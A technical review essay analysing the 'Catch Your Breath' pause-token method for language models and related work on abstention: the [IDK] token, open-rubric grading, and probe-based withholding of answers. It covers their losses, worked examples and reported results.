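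If accuracy falls with each step, with t = (0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4), answering immediately gives a loss of −log 0.7 = 0.36. Waiting for the last pause, as fixed-pause training requires, gives a loss of −log 0.4 = 0.92. CYB can reach the lower loss by setting d_1 to zero.

Fixed-pause training is the special case of CYB in which d is 1 at every step but the last, so for any given accuracies, the best choice of d gives a loss at least as low as a forced wait. CYB may not do better in practice, though, because training also changes the accuracies. A network read only at the last step can use all the earlier positions to prepare that prediction, while a network that might be read at any step has to produce a reasonable answer at each one. The model must also choose d without knowing t, because the correct next token isn't available when the model is in use, so it has to predict from the text whether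 another step will help.

A pretrained model has never produced the don't-know output, so Galashov and colleagues adjusted the output's score to give it a starting probability of about 90%. If the probability were exactly 90% at each of the first three steps, the model would reach the fourth step 73% of the time (0.9³). Training therefore begins close to fixed pauses, and the model learns where it can answer sooner. Models trained better when the starting probability was at least this high.

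### The pauses are there either way

Answering early saves no computation in these experiments. A program inserts the full number of pauses after every real token, both in training and in use, and the network computes vectors for all of them in every layer, even when the model answers at the first step. The don't-know outputs determine only which prediction counts. The pauses also stay in the context, so with three pauses per token, a text of 2,048 tokens takes up 8,192 positions.

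Galashov and colleagues acknowledge that saving computation isn't the purpose of CYB. They call its benefits over fixed pauses "essentially cost free". This is fair because the two methods use identical inputs and differ only in the loss and in where the prediction is read. Both use much more computation than a model without pauses. Langford and colleagues list additional generation steps among the drawbacks of an ordinary pause. Galashov and colleagues avoid most of the delay by sending each real token through the network together with its pauses, which is possible because the pauses don't depend on the model's output.

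They also describe a version that would insert a pause only when the model requests one, but they leave it to future work. It would keep unused pauses out of the context. However, the program could insert each pause only after the network had finished the previous step, so the steps would have to run one after another.

Research on looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly, gives another reason not to assume that letting a model decide when to stop saves compute. In *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) trained such models with a halting head, a small added layer that estimates after each run whether a token can stop. In a model with 370 million parameters, the head's probabilities implied an average of 3.7 runs out of a possible 8. But under the usual rule, which stops a token once its accumulated stopping probability reaches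 90%, tokens went through an average of 7.8 runs. Scoring the prediction after every run during training, strongly penalizing late stops, and loosening the stopping rule reduced the average to 2.8. A batch of 32 sequences still needed 4.4 runs because it had to wait for its slowest token.

### Lower perplexity from the same pauses

These are the perplexities on held-out web text in the November 2026 revision of *Catch Your Breath*.

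| Training | Gemma3-4B, fine-tuned | Gemma1-2B, fine-tuned | Gemma1-2B, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.670 | 12.173 | 12.893 |
| No pauses, four times as much text | 10.694 | 11.953 | – |
| One fixed pause | 10.512 | 12.098 | – |
| Two fixed pauses | 10.422 | 12.024 | – |
| Three fixed pauses | 10.359 | 11.983 | 12.500 |
| CYB, one pause | 10.351 | 11.865 | – |
| CYB, two pauses | 10.210 | 11.758 | – |
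| CYB, three pauses | 10.131 | 11.657 | 12.054 |

With three pauses, CYB lowered Gemma3-4B's perplexity by 5.1% compared with no pauses, while fixed pauses lowered it by 2.9%. For Gemma1-2B the reductions were 4.2% and 1.6%. A single CYB pause gave lower perplexity than three fixed pauses on Gemma1-2B (11.865 compared with 11.983) and very slightly lower perplexity on Gemma3-4B, while using two positions per real token instead of four.

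Each added pause helps less than the one before. On Gemma3-4B, the first pause accounts for 59% of the total gain from CYB, the second for 26% and the third for 15%. A developer who wants to limit context length could use one pause and keep more than half of the gain.

For Gemma1-2B, a single CYB pause worked better than training on four times as much real text, and it used half as many positions in training. The extra text had worked slightly better than three fixed pauses.

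When Galashov and colleagues trained Gemma1-2B from scratch, CYB had 3.6% lower perplexity than fixed pauses, compared with 2.7% lower in fine-tuning. Training from scratch used about 358 million sequences, 56 times as many as fine-tuning. The resulting model still had higher perplexity than the fine-tuned one (12.054 compared with 11.657), presumably because the fine-tuned model had already benefited from Google's original pretraining.

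These differences are far larger than the variation between repeated runs. But every model compared is from Google's Gemma family and has at most 4 billion parameters. Galashov and colleagues list testing other families and larger models as future work.

### Forced stops and a price for waiting

Galashov and colleagues attribute CYB's advantage to the model's control over when it answers. To test this, they took away part of that control by imposing a random time limit. Let ω_i be the probability that the limit falls at step i. A model that has reached step i must answer if the limit is i. If the limit is later, it answers with probability 1 − d_i as before. The stopping probability becomes

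s_i = d_1 × … × d_{i−1} × [ω_i + (1 − d_i)(ω_{i+1} + … + ω_M)].

Suppose all four limits are equally likely in the worked case above. The model now answers at the first step with probability 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.40, twice as often as before. The probabilities for the other steps are 0.40, 0.18 and 0.02. Expected accuracy falls from 0.38 to 0.28 and the loss rises from 0.97 to 1.27, although the accuracy at each step is unchanged.

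Fine-tuning Gemma1-2B under such limits made its perplexity much worse, both with four equally likely limits and with limits that fell mostly at the first or last step. The fine-tuning also made the model output don't-know more often. The researchers find this paradoxical and suggest that the increase may simply reflect the model's worse performance.

The damage from forcing the model to stop early supports their explanation less than it first appears to. A forced stop removes computation as well as control, and losing computation alone would hurt a model that makes good use of pauses. The worked case shows how much expected accuracy can fall for this reason. A cleaner test would keep the average number of steps the same and shuffle the stopping times among the tokens, so that only the match between each token and its delay was lost.

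Galashov and colleagues also tried a variant of the loss that pulls the stopping probabilities towards a target distribution ρ chosen in advance. At the optimum, the probability of stopping at step i, s_i, is proportional to ρ_i × t_i, where t_i is the accuracy at that step. With an even target and accuracies of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the model would answer at the first step one time in 16, even if it could predict that a later step would be more accurate. In the experiment, stopping times stayed near the target and varied little from token to token, and perplexity was poor for all three targets tested. This suggests that matching the delay to the token does matter, although the variant also changes the training signal for the predictions.

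Another variant kept the original loss and added a penalty for departing from a target. A weak penalty worked better than a strong one. With the weak penalty, the choice of target made little difference, probably because the penalty had little effect. The model waited longer than it did under plain CYB, but its perplexity was no lower.

Discounting was a much gentler way to speed the model up. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the factors for the four steps are 1, 0.99, 0.980 and 0.970. An answer that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.588 at step 3 and 0.582 at step 4, so the discount discourages the useless fourth step. More generally, another step is worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of being right by more than about 1.01, for instance from 60% to at least 60.7%. With the discount, the model stopped clearly earlier and its perplexity rose only slightly.

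Even without a discount, the model often answered before the last step. The loss does not penalize waiting itself, and a later position can attend to everything an earlier one could, so in principle more steps should never hurt. Galashov and colleagues were surprised that the model did not always use every step, and take this as further evidence that it benefits from choosing when to answer. Apparently the trained network sometimes predicts better at an early step, as in the case where accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.4.

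### Results on benchmarks

Perplexity averages over all words, including many that matter little, so Galashov and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned versions of Gemma3-4B on three standard benchmarks. At each step they took the most probable output. For example, if the don't-know output had a probability of 0.3 and the most probable word had 0.2, the model went on to another step, even though the probabilities of all the words added up to 0.7. Averaging the predictions of several steps might account for some of the gain in perplexity, but it can't account for any gain on the benchmarks, because this rule uses the prediction from only one step.

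The first row of this table is the released model before any of this training, and the scores are in percent.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B as released | 77.2 | 59.6 | 38.4 |
| Fine-tuned without pauses | 24.7 | 49.2 | 47.6 |
| Fine-tuned with three fixed pauses | 24.7 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| Fine-tuned with CYB, three pauses | 27.9 | 54.0 | 53.9 |

CYB has the highest score among the fine-tuned models on all three tests, but its HellaSwag result is very weak evidence of its merits, because 27.9% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The released model scores 77.2%, according to NVIDIA's *Gemma 3 model*, a copy of Google's model card. Either training on web text destroyed an ability the model had, or something about the test kept the models from showing it. One possibility is that they had to generate an answer, whereas the usual method compares the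 probabilities of the four endings.

The results on MMLU have a milder form of the same problem. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 59.6% for the released model, so all three versions got worse, and CYB lost the least. Differences in the test procedure could explain a few points of the drop. CYB did better than the other two versions, but nobody has shown that adding it to the released model improves that model's knowledge.

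After the web-text training, the models scored zero on GSM8K when they had no solved examples to follow. Galashov and colleagues therefore trained each one further on GSM8K's training problems, which is also why the models all score higher than the released model. They repeated this last stage ten times with the data in different orders. CYB averaged 53.91% and fixed pauses 53.16%, a difference of 0.75 points, or about 10 of the 1,319 test problems. The difference is statistically reliable across the ten runs (p = 0.019), but the runs apparently all started from the same web-text checkpoints, so the test doesn't cover variation from that earlier and much longer stage.

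Pauses alone added 5.6 points over the baseline on GSM8K, and letting the model choose when to answer added less than one further point. Solutions in this test include written reasoning, so the model can also make up for a prediction made too soon by writing out another step.

### Which words draw long pauses

The number of steps that the model uses varies a great deal from one token to the next. Galashov and colleagues sorted tokens by how long the model usually waits after them, and by whether that wait depends on the context. Some of their examples are:

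| Usual wait after the token | Similar in every context | Depends on the context |
|---|---|---|
| Short | isn, didn, according, able, plenty | New, World, to, of, single letters |
| Long | students, players, devices, patients, teams | images, site, College, code, is |

The model waits before predicting the next token, so these patterns concern what follows each word. "Isn" is followed by an apostrophe and a "t", "according" usually by "to", and "plenty" usually by "of", so the model has little to gain from further steps. In one passage, it also took few steps while predicting a string of digits and many after the word "traditional". The right number of steps after "New" depends on the context, since the next word may be an obvious "York" or the rest of a name that the model has to look for earlier in the text.

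Nearly all the words with consistently long waits are plural nouns. A plural noun often ends a phrase, and the sentence can then continue in many ways. "Students", for example, can be followed by "who", "in", "are" or a full stop.

Eye-tracking studies of human readers inspired the method. In an example from 1980 that Galashov and colleagues reproduce, a reader looked at "Flywheels" at the start of a passage for more than one and a half seconds, and at the word "of" for less than a tenth of a second. Readers also slow down when an idiom such as "break the ice" turns out to be meant literally. The parallel with CYB is loose, because a reader usually lingers to understand the current word, while the model takes more steps to predict the next one. For example, "Students" is easy to read, but the word after it is hard to predict. More steps may help the model use earlier text to narrow down the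 possibilities, but the next word also depends partly on what the writer chooses to say.

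## What the request for more time measures

The CYB loss compares the model's accuracy now with its accuracy later. Both can be very low, so the loss does not measure whether the model is sure enough to answer. Galashov and colleagues nevertheless interpret a long wait after a word like "students" as a sign that the model is unsure what comes next, and write that CYB "obtains an explicit measure of uncertainty" through the don't-know output.

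### What the loss rewards

Let V_i be the score the model can expect from step i onwards, where a correct answer at step i earns the discount factor γ_i and a wrong one earns nothing. The model either answers now or moves on, so

V_i = (1 − d_i) × γ_i t_i + d_i × V_{i+1}, with V_M = γ_M t_M at the last step.

The loss is −log V_1. Raising d_i moves probability from an answer worth γ_i t_i to a continuation worth V_{i+1}, and this matters only if the model gets as far as step i. The gradient is therefore

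∂L/∂d_i = −(d_1 × … × d_{i−1}) × (V_{i+1} − γ_i t_i) / V_1.

(The appendix to *Catch Your Breath* has V_i in the denominator. Differentiating −log V_1 gives V_1, but both are positive, so the sign is the same.)

Training moves d_i against the gradient, so it raises the don't-know probability when V_{i+1} is larger than γ_i t_i and lowers it when V_{i+1} is smaller. The difference between V_{i+1} and γ_i t_i closely resembles what research on how long to deliberate calls the value of a computation, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of deliberating. In CYB, the discount acts as the cost.

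The level of accuracy has no effect on the gradient. Multiplying every t_i by the same number changes the difference in the numerator and the V_1 in the denominator by the same factor, so the gradient stays the same. For example, the don't-know output gets the same training signal whether the model gets a token right 95% of the time at every step or 5% of the time at every step.

### Two tokens

Suppose the discount is 0.99 per step. The model's accuracy on one token is stuck at 0.05, while on another it rises from 0.60 to 0.80 after one pause.

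| Step | Stuck token: accuracy | After discount | Improving token: accuracy | After discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0500 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0495 | 0.80 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.0490 | 0.80 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.0485 | 0.80 | 0.776 |

On the stuck token, waiting is worth at most 0.0495 and answering is worth 0.05, so the loss trains the model to answer immediately, although it will be wrong 19 times out of 20. On the improving token, waiting is worth at least 0.776 and answering is worth 0.60, so the loss trains the model to output don't-know, although its first answer would probably be right. Interpreting the don't-know output as an admission of ignorance would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

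The two signals also differ in strength. If d is 0.9 at each of the first three steps, the gradient for d_1 is about +0.03 on the stuck token and −0.23 on the improving one.

Without a discount, waiting and answering are both worth 0.05 on the stuck token, so the gradient there is zero. Galashov and colleagues used no discount in their main experiments, so such tokens gave the don't-know output no training signal. The probability of that output on these tokens depends on what the model learned from other tokens and on the starting value of about 90%. When that model requests more time, waiting may therefore help, or it may just do no harm.

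### How closely requests follow gains

The gradient describes what the loss rewards, but a trained model may have learned it only partly. To check, Galashov and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between the don't-know probability, d_i, and the accuracy gained at the next step, t_{i+1} − t_i. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking tokens by don't-know probability gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy gained.

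| Training | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.383 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Discount of 0.99 per step | 0.381 | 0.208 | 0.309 |

All of these are positive, so the requests contain some information about where a pause will help. If the don't-know probability and the gain from a pause followed a joint normal distribution, the token with the higher don't-know probability in a random pair would gain more about 63% of the time at step 1, 55% at step 2 and 59% at step 3. That can be enough to improve an average over millions of tokens, such as perplexity, but a single request is only weak evidence that a pause will help at that token.

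Galashov and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all three undiscounted correlations, and note that this is partly due to the sample size. If the 59.8 million tokens in the evaluation set were independent observations, a correlation of 0.0005 would be significant at the same level. Tokens from the same text aren't independent, but even if each of the 160,000 sequences counted as one observation, a correlation of about 0.01 would be significant. The p-values rule out a correlation of zero, but nobody would have expected zero from a model trained on this loss.

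The correlations might understate what the model has learned, because they measure the gain on the word that actually came next. Suppose that "who" follows 80% of the time and "in" 20%, and that a pause moves the model from an even split to those probabilities. The measured gain is +0.30 when the next word is "who" and −0.30 when it is "in", though the pause was equally useful in both cases. No forecast made before the word appears could predict that difference.

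The measure also covers only the next step, while the loss counts all later steps. With accuracies of 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, the model should request more time at step 1 even though accuracy doesn't improve at step 2. The measure and the loss give the same rule for when to wait only at step 3. The difference between them can't be the main reason for the low values, because the correlation is lower at step 3 than at step 1.

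A more serious problem is that low confidence alone could produce a positive correlation. A token that the model already gets right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, while one at 40% has much more room. A model that requested more time whenever it was unsure might then seem to be forecasting gains. One way to check is a partial correlation, which Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, used to separate the effects of a question's difficulty and its position in an exam. For CYB, with g for the gain and t for present accuracy, it would be

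r(d, g given t) = (r_dg − r_dt × r_gt) / √((1 − r_dt²)(1 − r_gt²)).

Galashov and colleagues report r_dg but not the other two correlations. If both were −0.3, the value at step 1 would fall only from 0.38 to 0.32. If both were −0.6, it would fall to 0.04, and low confidence would explain nearly all of the apparent forecasting. The only evidence against that explanation is anecdotal. Digits are usually hard to guess, so a model that paused whenever it was unsure should have slowed down on the string of digits mentioned earlier, but this one didn't.

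Work on looped models suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *RecurTrace* (2026) reports that a looped model stops too late if it runs until it reaches a set confidence. One likely reason is that it never reaches that confidence on some questions. More loops can also lower accuracy. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 54.7% on a set of mathematics questions after two loops and 47.5% after sixteen.

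*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) trains for the gain more directly. It freezes the finished language model, measures how much each further loop lowers the loss on each token, and trains a small gate to continue where the improvement exceeds a set amount and stop elsewhere. On the stuck token in the table above, this gate would get a clear label to stop, whereas undiscounted CYB gives no signal. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) also found that small predictors added to a pretrained model can estimate how much a question would benefit from more computation, though far from perfectly. Language models therefore seem to contain usable information about the gain, and it may be possible to improve on CYB's modest correlations.

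### Unfinished computation or random text

Galashov and colleagues call the model's uncertainty epistemic in an unusual sense, because it lasts only until the model has done enough computation. They also write that the CYB loss can in principle distinguish epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the text. They contrast this with the method of Kim, Kim and Thorne, which puts pauses before unlikely words regardless of why they are unlikely. The criticism is fair, since token probabilities cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty on their own, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

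The claim about unfinished computation fits the gradient, which reinforces a request for more time only where later steps help. The claim about randomness is harder to assess, because accuracy might also fail to improve for other reasons. The accuracies in the table are illustrative, and the last column applies the abstention rule with a threshold of 75%.

| What the model has to predict | Accuracy, step 1 → step 4 | Trained response at step 1, with discount | Best final act |
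|---|---|---|---|
| "to" after "according" | 0.99 → 0.99 | answer | answer |
| The next toss of a fair coin | 0.50 → 0.50 | answer | abstain |
| A birthday absent from the training data | 0.003 → 0.003 | answer | abstain |
| A distant digit of π | 0.10 → 0.10 | answer | abstain |
| A sum the model can nearly do | 0.60 → 0.80 | request more time | answer |
| A much harder sum | 0.05 → 0.20 | request more time | abstain |

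CYB with a discount separates the last two rows from the coin toss. But it treats the coin toss, the birthday and the word "to" the same way, even though uncertainty about the birthday is epistemic in the ordinary sense. So the loss can distinguish uncertainty that a few pauses would reduce from everything else, which is narrower than distinguishing epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) uses a second, much larger model to separate cases like the birthday from cases like the coin toss. If the larger model is confident about a token, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic, and otherwise as roughly aleatoric. CYB compares a model only with itself a few steps later, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Labels from a larger model could show whether the don't-know output is higher on tokens that the larger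 model can predict.

The digit of π raises a further problem, because more computation would determine it but three pauses are far too few. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines information so that the boundary between structure and randomness depends on how much computation the observer has. For a model limited to four steps, the digit is effectively random. Since pauses add no depth, a long chain of dependent steps could look just as random, even if the model could easily solve it by reasoning in writing.

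### Adding an option to stay silent

CYB allows none of the four abstentions in the table's last column. A "don't know" at step 3 leads to a forced answer at step 4, even if accuracy has not improved. Similar terms cause the same confusion elsewhere. In *EERO* (2024), which describes a network that can answer from an intermediate layer, "rejecting" an input means passing it to the next layer.

As an illustration, suppose the model can also stay silent at the last step, with probability a, and that silence earns a fixed score c between 0 and 1. Leaving out the discount, the value of the last step becomes

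V_M = (1 − a) × t_M + a × c.

Raising a increases this value when t_M is below c and reduces it when t_M is above c. The model should therefore abstain when t_M, its last accuracy, is below c, which is the earlier threshold rule with c as the threshold. If c is 0.5, the model should abstain on the stuck token, where its last accuracy is 0.05, and answer on the improving one, where it is 0.80.

The new option changes what the don't-know output means. On the stuck token, V_4 is now 0.5, so the loss trains the model to request more time at every earlier step just to reach the option of silence. To avoid this, a developer could offer silence at every step and discount it like an answer. Silence would then be worth 0.5 at step 1 and 0.495 at step 2, so the model should choose it immediately.

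Waiting before abstaining can still be the right choice. Suppose abstaining is worth c = 0.5 and the model has a 40% chance of being right, but one more step will show, with even odds, that the chance is either 80% or zero. Answering now is worth 0.4, and abstaining now is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, because the extra step lets the model answer in the good case and abstain in the bad one.

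One detail that would need attention in a real version is the logarithm in the loss, which penalizes confident errors so heavily that the model would sometimes stay silent when it should answer. Let q be the true chance that its best answer is right, and let c be at least 0.5. The loss is lowest if the model always stays silent when q is below c, as it should, and stays silent with probability (1 − q)/(1 − c) when q is above c. With c at 0.75 and q at 0.9, it would withhold a good answer 40% of the time. Training on the expected score itself, without the logarithm, would remove this effect.

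The other limitation is that CYB scores single tokens. Many words can follow "students", so the model's accuracy on the next one may be 5% even when it has every fact it needs. If the model could stay silent at each word, it would often do so only because many words would fit. To be useful, the option would have to apply to a whole answer, with a score for whether that answer is correct.

### Related experiments

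No published study appears to have trained a model to choose at each pause between answering, pausing again and abstaining. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it studies written reasoning rather than pause tokens. In its setup, a correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining at any point earns a fixed reward, which corresponds to c. The paper proves that the best policy abstains exactly when the expected value of continuing falls below that reward.

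To apply this, they trained a probe to estimate, after every token of a solution, the chance that the final answer would be right. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, accuracy on the rest was 64%, compared with 34% for the best method that decided whether to abstain before any reasoning. For a larger Qwen model, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 69% when the decision came before any reasoning. In these tests, the partly written solution added a good deal of information about whether the answer would be right, beyond what the question provided.

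The probe can only cut a solution short, and the language model never learns to request more steps. The practical rule also compares the reward with the chance that the unmodified model will eventually be right. In the 40% example, the rule would abstain at once and give up the 0.65. Davidov and colleagues account for this in their theory by subtracting the value of solutions that would have recovered from the guaranteed advantage over deciding at one fixed point.

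*Know What You Don't Know* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) uses a classifier at each layer that can give a label, continue to the next layer or defer to an expert. But it trains the decision to defer on an input's average difficulty across layers. If the probability of the right label goes 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, the average is the same as if it had stayed at 0.5. The system therefore learns to treat inputs that the later layers get right the same as inputs that stay uncertain throughout.

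Other researchers have combined abstention with control over the length of written reasoning. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) lets a model skip problems when several share one token limit. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for abstaining correctly and penalizes reasoning that continues after it has established whether the question lacks necessary information. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a model to abstain, and a program outside the model can then ask again when it does. This turns an abstention into a delay, but the program decides whether to ask again, and the model's output is the same whether or not another attempt would help.

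## Training a model to decline, and whether longer computation helps

Giving a model more steps doesn't create an incentive to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of training and grading language models reward guessing over abstaining.

### Why models guess

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They compare generating true statements with labelling statements as valid or false, when half the examples are valid and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do the labelling if a program marks a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

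share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × (share of examples mislabelled) − V/E − δ,

where V/E is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, and δ measures miscalibration. Take a birthday that never appears in the training text, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. No date stands out, so the program labels them all false and gets the valid half of its examples wrong. With V/E = 1/364 and δ = 0, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is how often blind guessing fails.

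For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times.

The bound is informative only for a model that is close to calibrated. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it predicts text very badly. Later training could therefore remove these errors, but some remain, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how models are evaluated. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score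 a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score a 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so they tend to select for guessing.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubric" questions, which include the scores for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. They tested these on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, with and without an agreement check meant to reduce errors. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. In this table, the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and each arrow goes from the result without the check to the result with it.

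| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Net score, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raises every model's net score but lowers its accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. Stating the rubric without the check also helps, raising GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18.

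A rubric can also show that a model is able to answer more questions correctly than its accuracy suggests. GPT-5-mini often abstains, so it got only 16.0% of the ordinary questions right, compared with 20.6% for o4-mini. When the questions included an instruction to make a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

One objection to the proposal, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely state a penalty, so questions without one are closer to actual use. Their three categories also leave no room for a hedged reply such as "I would guess Oasis". Their claim that the check helps at every penalty, including zero, depends on a change of method. There is no reason to abstain without a penalty, so in that case they had the model pick the better of its two answers. The resulting gain (0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5) is not evidence about abstention.

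A more basic problem is that a model can be told the rule and still be unable to follow it. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Moon's small open models hardly reacted to a stated threshold. Better grading would expose this overconfidence and reward developers for fixing it, but the model would still need a usable estimate of whether it is right.

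### A token for "I don't know"

In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) train a model to express that estimate through one new token, [IDK]. Ordinary models can begin an abstention in many ways, and *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) lists 17 opening tokens, including "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". With [IDK], the program only has to check for one token.

The training text is ordinary text, with no labels for what the model knows. At each position, the procedure is as follows.

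1. The model assigns a probability to every token.
2. If the correct next token has the highest probability, the usual loss applies, plus a penalty on any probability given to [IDK].
3. If another token has the highest probability, the program moves a fraction λ of the target from the correct token to [IDK].

The fraction is

λ = Π × (1 − p(correct) / p(top)),

where p(top) is the highest probability given to any token and Π is a cap, set to 1/2. The loss in the third step is then

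L = −(1 − λ) log p(correct) − λ log p([IDK]).

Suppose the model gives "The Smiths" a probability of 0.40 and "Oasis" 0.10 as the band that first played at the Boardwalk. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and training pulls the model towards a probability of 0.625 for "Oasis" and 0.375 for [IDK]. If the model had given "Oasis" 0.36, λ would be only 0.05.

Without safeguards, the model learned to output [IDK] almost everywhere. One safeguard is the cap, which keeps [IDK] from getting a larger share of the target than the correct token. The other is the penalty in the second step, −log(1 − p([IDK])), which discourages [IDK] where the model is already right.

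[IDK] can become the model's top prediction even though the correct token always keeps at least half of the target, because the correct token changes from one example to the next. Over many birthdays that the model can't recall, each date gets an average of about 0.14% of the target, while [IDK] gets nearly 50% every time. By contrast, if the model predicts a fair coin toss with 0.51 for heads and 0.49 for tails, λ is zero when heads comes up and 0.02 when tails does, so [IDK] gets almost no training signal, although the model is wrong half the time. This happens because λ depends on how far the correct token's probability falls below the top token's, which is not the same as the chance of an error.

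Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, on one billion tokens this way. They tested it on completing factual sentences and compared it with a method that samples several answers from the original model and abstains unless more than half have the same meaning. Precision is the percentage of given answers that are right, and recall is the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly. The two are equal for the original model because it always answers.

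| Questions | Original model | Agreement among samples: precision, recall | [IDK] training: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 | 70.1, 38.9 | 71.1, 40.6 |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 | 88.0, 65.4 | 88.5, 65.5 |
| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 | 70.2, 44.5 | 72.0, 44.3 |
| TriviaQA | 52.0 | 68.5, 52.5 | 72.5, 52.0 |
| PopQA | 35.5 | 68.7, 20.4 | 78.1, 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the model lost no correct answers overall and made far fewer errors. It lost many more correct answers on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. Out of 100 PopQA questions, the original model got about 36 right and 64 wrong, while the [IDK] model got 20 or 21 right, got about 6 wrong, and abstained on the rest. The training made the model much worse by accuracy alone, but if each error subtracts 3 points, its score rose from −158 to +3.

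Further training on the same text with the ordinary loss barely changed the results, so the improvement from [IDK] training didn't come from new knowledge. Its advantage over sampling is small on three of the five datasets. Sampling needs no special training, but the model has to generate several answers per question. [IDK] training uses a billion tokens once and adds no computation afterwards.

The method failed on the two smallest models Cohen and colleagues tried, which had 70 and 160 million parameters. The new token's starting probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, which made the loss enormous. They suggest raising the starting probability, much as Galashov and colleagues later did for CYB's don't-know output, which requests another step.

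Like CYB, [IDK] training has difficulty with single tokens because it can treat a free choice of words as missing knowledge. When testing document summarization, the researchers had to ignore [IDK] because the model was likely to produce it somewhere in a long text. They suggest applying the loss only to tokens that state facts, such as names.

### Abstention without training for it

If sampling comes close to [IDK] training, it is fair to ask what training a model to abstain adds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that a method can reduce errors among the answers it gives either by answering better or by withholding the right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. After training, it answers 70. Of the 30 it withholds, 24 would have been wrong, and it now gets a net 5 more of the others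 right. That leaves 40 − 24 − 5 = 11 errors in 70 answers, or 16%. In general, if c is the share of questions answered and r₀ the original error rate, the new error rate is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

G_ans is the net number of corrected answers per question answered (5/70 here), and G_dis is the share of unanswered questions that the original model got wrong (24/30).

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For comparison, they withheld the answers on which each original model's samples agreed least, until it answered as many questions as its TruthRL version. On average, the original model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined to answer and 84.6% of those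 withheld in the comparison. TruthRL still made fewer errors because it had also learned to answer better.

This suggested a simpler method. Zhang and colleagues trained each model only to answer correctly, with no option to abstain, then fitted a probe to the trained model's internal vectors to estimate whether an answer was right. A program withholds any answer whose probe score falls below an adjustable cut-off. The table gives average error rates, in percent, with the cut-off set to match the answer rate of each abstention-trained model.

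| Abstention training | Its error rate | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0 | 24.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL | 26.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 32.0 | 26.1 | 22.6 |

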